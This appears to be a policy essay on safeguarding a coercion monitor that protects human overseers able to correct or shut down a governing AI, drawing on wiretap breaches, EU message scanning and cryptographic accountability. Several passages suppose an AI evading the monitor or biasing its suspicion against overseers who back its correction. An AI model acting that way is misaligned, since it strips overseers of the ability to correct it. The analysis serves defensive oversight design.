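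| Panel | Chance that coercion can block any correction, if coercions are independent | Same chance, if one coercer may reach everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 overseers | 1 in 440 | 1 in 54 |
| 30 overseers | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 52 |
| 15 overseers and a monitor | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 81 |

Doubling the panel makes blocking about 25 times less likely in the first case but doesn't help in the second. If a correction has exactly the support it needs, one threat can defeat it on either panel, but on the larger one the coercer can pick the most vulnerable of twenty supporters instead of ten.

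On these assumptions, monitoring protects less than doubling the panel does when overseers are coerced independently, but more when one coercer can threaten everyone. Its advantage in the second case depends on the monitor catching each victim separately. A governing AI that had learned to evade the monitor could do so for all fifteen overseers at once, and the risk would return to 1 in 54.

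## Who should control the tools?

Anyone who controlled the monitor could influence all fifteen overseers without threatening any of them. For example, they could stop it from detecting coercion by a particular person, or use it to cast suspicion on overseers who favour a shutdown. Control consists of at least six powers, which different people could hold.

| Power | How its holder could abuse it | Would the overseers notice? |
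|---|---|---|
| Defining coercion | Count meetings with critics of the AI as "outside pressure" | Yes, if the definition is public |
| Writing and updating the program | Add an exception, so that threats from one sender never raise an alarm | Only if somebody compares the running program with the approved one |
| Supplying the hardware | Sign a false report about which program is running | Probably not |
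| Holding the keys | Approve a secret change or open stored records | Only if every use of a key leaves a public trace |
| Receiving alarms | Ignore a true alarm, or exploit an overseer who is already frightened | Hardly ever |
| Switching the system off | Stop the checks in the week of a vote | Yes, because the weekly reports would stop |

Abusing an alarm takes no technical skill. If a true alarm goes to only one security officer, that officer can ignore it and nobody else will know it existed. Sending every alarm to two people from different institutions would make alarms harder to suppress, but more people would then learn of the false ones.

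### Two captured wiretap systems

Telephone companies build wiretapping into their networks so that police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's calls. In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders used this feature to tap about 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network (Prevelakis and Spinellis, *The Athens Affair*, 2007). The targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and members of civil rights groups.

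Vodafone's switches, the computers that connect calls, came from the Swedish company Ericsson, whose wiretapping system had two parts. One part copied a call to a second line. The other was a management program in which staff entered each request for a tap, so that an auditor could compare the requests with the taps that were running. An upgrade in 2003 gave Vodafone the copying software, but the company hadn't bought the management program, so it had no list of requests to check the taps against.

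The intruders altered 29 blocks of the switches' software and hid the changes from the commands technicians used to list running programs. By typing six spaces after a harmless command, they could turn off a switch's transaction log and the alarm that should have reported that the log was off.

In January 2005, the intruders' own update accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving, which led Ericsson to investigate and find their software. Vodafone quickly removed it, which almost certainly warned the intruders. Vodafone later wiped access logs during an upgrade and threw away visitor books under its normal retention rules. It also reported the matter to the prime minister's office instead of directly to Greece's independent authority for communications privacy. By 2007 nobody had established who was responsible.

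The missing management program is the most important part of this story for the panel. Engineers should finish the tools for auditing the monitor before anyone switches it on, and they should leave out any search that nobody has approved. The panel also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for how to preserve evidence and which outside body to call.

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of these companies. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that American police and intelligence agencies had requested under court orders. China denied involvement.

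Records of this kind can show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the Americans have discovered. A list of alarms could similarly show a coercer which threats had gone unnoticed. The panel could delete each alarm once somebody had dealt with it, but auditors would then have less to examine.

### Message scanning in the EU

A monitoring system's lawful owners can also widen it openly, for reasons many people find persuasive. In 2021 a temporary EU law allowed messaging companies to scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse. The law was due to end in 2024, but legislators extended it to April 2026. It then lapsed, and by June governments were trying to bring it back, as Euronews reported in *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026). In July the EU adopted a new version, which runs until 3 April 2028.

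Negotiators are also working on permanent rules. At least nine governments want companies to be able to search for images already confirmed as abuse, for new images, and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending sexual abuse. That count comes from a leaked German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The European Parliament wants searches only for confirmed images. It also insists that searches target specific users and have a judge's permission, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026).

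Software can find known images by comparing them with a list, but it has to interpret a conversation to recognise grooming. Interpreting conversations is much closer to what a coercion monitor would do, and it leaves more room for mistakes.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so any scanning has to happen on their phones. The European Commission's original proposal in 2022 covered encrypted messages, but by late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded them. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side, to remove the voluntary scheme's explicit protection of encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow scanning on phones. Ambassadors met on 2 December and the talks are due to end on 8 December, though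 Reuter thinks that is far from certain.

Supporters of wider scanning point to the scale of the abuse. Spain's representative said that campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the plan, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed a letter opposing indiscriminate scanning. The measure was supposed to last three years but will have been in force for most of seven, and those in charge of it are now discussing what else to scan for.

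Apple proposed a technical limit on such growth in 2021, when it planned to check photos on iPhones. It would have searched only for image fingerprints that child-protection organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied, so that no single government could quietly add a banned political cartoon. Critics objected that a government could pass a law ordering Apple to search for more, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. The panel could similarly let two separate institutions veto any new definition of coercion, but a legislature could override that too.

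### Candidates for control

The governing AI's developer knows better than most people how the AI might put pressure on an overseer, and could repair a faulty monitor quickly. But the developer may lose money if the panel shuts the AI down. The developer can probably also change the AI's behaviour, and the overseers are a check on how it does so. If the developer also ran the monitor, it could weaken that check.

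An elected government has a public mandate and commands the police, who would have to free a hostage anyway. Voters can also remove it. But governments have a long record of coercing people, including their own officials, and this one would have an unusually strong interest in who controls its AI. It would probably also rely on the AI for advice on how to run the monitor.

The overseers have the strongest claim to decide how much privacy they give up, since it is theirs. Many legislatures and courts similarly discipline their own members, to stop outsiders from removing them. But if ten of the fifteen overseers could vote to change the monitor, they could use it against the other five, and a coercer who controlled six could stop the panel from repairing it.

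An independent body, such as a national audit office, has no direct stake in how the panel votes and can keep its specialists when the government changes. But whoever appoints its leaders and funds it could still influence it. It also depends on others to give it information, and the Greek authority's independence helped little while Vodafone was talking to the prime minister's office instead.

*Moral hazards in AGI development*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that overseeing an AI's programmers may only move the temptation to abuse power from the programmers to the overseers. It favors dividing control by requiring both groups to agree before the AI carries out a task. It adds that this requirement would not hold in practice if one side could rebuild the technology in a month without the other.

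Requiring five people to approve a search through the monitor makes little difference if a minister can order a bank to hand over an overseer's records directly. Dividing control also causes delays and gives a coercer who only wants to prevent repairs more people to threaten.

### When the AI judges its correctors

The governing AI might seem the most capable candidate. It would have no personal reason to misuse the tools, as an official might to look up a former partner, and if it already held the overseers' tax and hospital records, nobody new would have to see them. Arbital also suggests that one reason to eventually want an advanced AI that no human commands is to limit how long people are exposed to the temptations of power. It doesn't recommend this for the first advanced AI, because the safety problems would be far harder.

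The overseers are there in case the AI's judgement is wrong. An AI that wrongly believes it needs no correction will probably also misjudge the people who want to correct it, and it can do so in good faith.

Suppose the AI is convinced that a proposed correction is a mistake and that most coercers want it to pass. It therefore expects 10% of free overseers to support the correction, but 90% of coerced ones. Now two overseers show the same sign of stress, which is 90 times as common under coercion. One supports the correction and the other opposes it. Starting from the earlier odds of 1 in 7,799, the AI would calculate:

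supporter: (1 / 7,799) × 90 × (0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 1 / 10

opponent: (1 / 7,799) × 90 × (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 1 / 780

The AI would be about 80 times as suspicious of the supporter, given the same evidence of stress. Its arithmetic would be correct, but its mistaken belief about the correction would cause the whole difference. An AI trying to avoid correction could produce the same result deliberately.

The governing AI could still pass on evidence of a threat, as any citizen could. Somebody else should decide what to do about it and know where the tip came from.

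### The regress argument

There is an old objection to any system of oversight, which in this case goes as follows:

1. Anyone who can coerce enough overseers can misuse or disable their power over the AI, so somebody should watch for coercion.
2. The watchers must either see the overseers' private records or control a machine that does.
3. This gives the watchers the means to coerce overseers, and gives other people a reason to coerce the watchers.
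4. Anyone in that position needs watching, for the same reason as the overseers.
5. Nobody can reliably watch themselves, so a second group must watch the first, a third must watch the second, and so on.

The chain of watchers therefore either never ends or ends with people whom nobody watches.

The fourth premise does not account for how much power each group has. Someone who can only delay a software update is much less dangerous than someone who can read an overseer's messages, and may need no more watching than a bank clerk. The fifth premise allows an arrangement in which the overseers and the people who run the monitor check each other. This protects against separate acts of corruption, but it fails if one coercer can reach everyone involved.

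Trask and colleagues would get around the second premise with blind audits, in which auditors run agreed tests on data they can't see. For example, an auditor could ask whether the monitor had ever run a search outside its approved list and get a yes-or-no answer. Trask and colleagues call this "a solution" to the problem of recursive oversight.

The technique has already worked among cooperating organizations. Harack describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. But Harack warns that the hardware used in such demonstrations wasn't designed to resist a great power.

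Blind auditing only partly answers the regress argument. Somebody still has to approve the tests, and some useful tests need data that shouldn't exist. For example, to check whether false alarms fell mostly on supporters of a correction, an auditor would need a record of how each overseer voted, which a panel with secret ballots would try not to keep.

A blind auditor can't explore a system the way investigators of the Athens wiretaps did. They began with undelivered text messages, a symptom nobody would have thought to test for, and then searched complete copies of the switches' memory. The intruders had also altered the switches' reports about themselves, so a test that relied on those reports would have found nothing wrong. Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof could expose an altered program, but the auditor would still have to work out what to test for.

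Each overseer could fill part of this gap by reading a log of everything the monitor had done with their own records. This would expose no secrets to anyone new, and overseers would recognise a strange search about themselves more easily than an auditor would. A coercer might demand the log to find out whether a threat had raised an alarm, so the panel should release it only after perhaps a year.

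### Remedies and the abuses they stop

No single safeguard covers all six powers.

| Remedy | Abuse it stops or exposes | Abuse it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | Hidden exceptions in ordinary software | Running a different program from the published one |
| Reproducible builds | Publishing one program and installing another | Flaws that every inspector overlooks |
| Public log of programs | A secret version aimed at one overseer | A harmful change made in public |
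| Several key-holders | One insider acting alone | Collusion, or threats to enough of them |
| Expiry date | Monitoring that continues because nobody reviews it | Routine renewal |
| Outside audit | Kinds of misuse that auditors think to test for | Kinds that they don't |
| Proofs of use | Unauthorised searches and false totals | Searches that nobody records |

A compiler translates a program's published source code, which people can read, into the file that a computer runs. Two compilations of the same source can differ slightly, for example because the compiler inserts the date. A reproducible build removes such differences, so three universities could each compile the monitor's source, check that they got identical files, and compare the files' fingerprint with the one in the enclave's report.

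Inspection is less informative if the monitor contains a language model. Inspectors can confirm that the enclave is using the approved model, but they can't learn what it will flag by reading its billions of parameters, so they would have to test it.

Public logs already protect web browsing. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites' identities, issued a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. Chrome now rejects certificates unless public logs have accepted them. A company can still issue a false certificate, but it can't easily do so in secret. The overseers' phones could similarly send records only to programs whose fingerprints had been in a public log for at least thirty days. Each entry would include a fingerprint of the entries before it, so nobody could change an old entry unnoticed. The phones could also check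 with one another that they were all getting the same log.

The thirty-day wait would also delay urgent repairs. If somebody found a serious flaw, the panel could suspend the monitor and rely on private conversations until the new version was ready.

A log of programs doesn't show how people use them. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, tackle this problem for US surveillance orders, which judges often seal so that suspects don't find out. Courts forget to unseal many of them, and much of what the public knows comes from companies' voluntary reports. Google, for instance, reported 27,850 requests from American law enforcement in 2016, concerning 57,392 accounts. The proposed system has four steps:

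1. A judge who approves an order posts a cryptographic commitment to it on a public ledger, with the date on which the seal ends.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. The proof can hide which of the past month's orders it was.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplies and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
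4. The courts use secure multiparty computation to publish totals, such as how many judges ordered data from Google more than ten times. Each judge divides their figures among twelve appeal courts, and the figures stay secret unless all twelve are compromised.

The second step addresses cases like that of a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With that step in place, the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge would have posted a matching order.

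Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology can't force people to record what they do. If an agency and a company collude, they can post nothing to the ledger. The remaining safeguard is a trial, where a judge can ask whether the evidence has matching ledger entries, but a coercion monitor would rarely lead to a trial. Overseers' phones could provide part of this check by refusing any request that wasn't in the ledger, but they couldn't stop a bank from handing over records directly.

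Frankle and colleagues point out that in an area with little crime, a single entry might alert a criminal organisation. A panel of fifteen overseers is so small that almost any entry could alert a coercer. To prevent this, the operators could post fifteen entries every week, whether or not anybody had approved a closer look at an overseer, and publish the true total once a year.

A proof that officials followed a rule doesn't show that the rule is fair. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park propose cryptographic accountability for cases where a government keeps the details of a law, and sometimes its existence, secret. If the panel hid its definition of coercion to make evasion harder, it would create a small secret law. It would do better to publish the definition and keep only some of the detection methods secret.

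Expiry dates force someone to reconsider the monitor, but the EU's experience suggests that renewal can become routine. The panel could require each renewal to pass by the same majority as the original decision, and the monitor would stop if the vote failed. A coercer who controlled six overseers could then end the monitoring, but everyone would know that it had ended.

### Threats to the key-holders

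A plausible division of the six powers would keep the governing AI and its developer out of all of them.

| Power | Possible holder | Check on the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Defining coercion | The legislature | Ten overseers must agree to any change |
| Writing the program | A contractor with no ties to the AI's developer | Independent groups compile and test it |
| Supplying the hardware | Two chipmakers | Inspectors choose and examine the machines |
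| Holding the keys | Seven people from separate institutions | Five must approve any change, in public |
| Receiving alarms | The panel's counsellor and an officer of an independent body | Each sees whether the other responds |
| Switching the system off | The independent body | It must announce this at once, and overseers then get checks in person |

Cryptography can ensure that no key-holder can act alone, but it can't stop someone from threatening several of them. If a change needs approval from five of seven key-holders, a coercer must threaten five to force it through or three to block it. If each key-holder independently has a 10% chance of being under coercion when a change comes up, the chance that a coercer can force it through is about 1 in 5,700, and the chance that a coercer can block it is about 1 in 39.

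This imbalance would be dangerous on the panel, where blocking a correction could leave a faulty AI in power. It is much safer for the monitor, because if a change is blocked, the old program keeps running and the independent body can switch it off if it is faulty. The panel should therefore set a high threshold for changes to the monitor and make the monitor easy to stop.

A forced change is more likely if one coercer can reach every key-holder. If, as assumed earlier, there is a 2% chance that a single coercer threatens the whole group and each member has a 50% chance of giving in, the chance of a forced change rises to about 1 in 215. Choosing key-holders from several countries, whose records the governing AI doesn't hold, would reduce that risk more than adding key-holders from the same capital.

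Because of the thirty-day wait, a coercer who forced five key-holders to approve a harmful program would have to keep all of them quiet while outsiders examined it. If any of the five withdrew their approval in that time, the program would never reach the overseers' phones. The key-holders could therefore rely on ordinary police protection and a duress signal, without a monitor reading their own messages.
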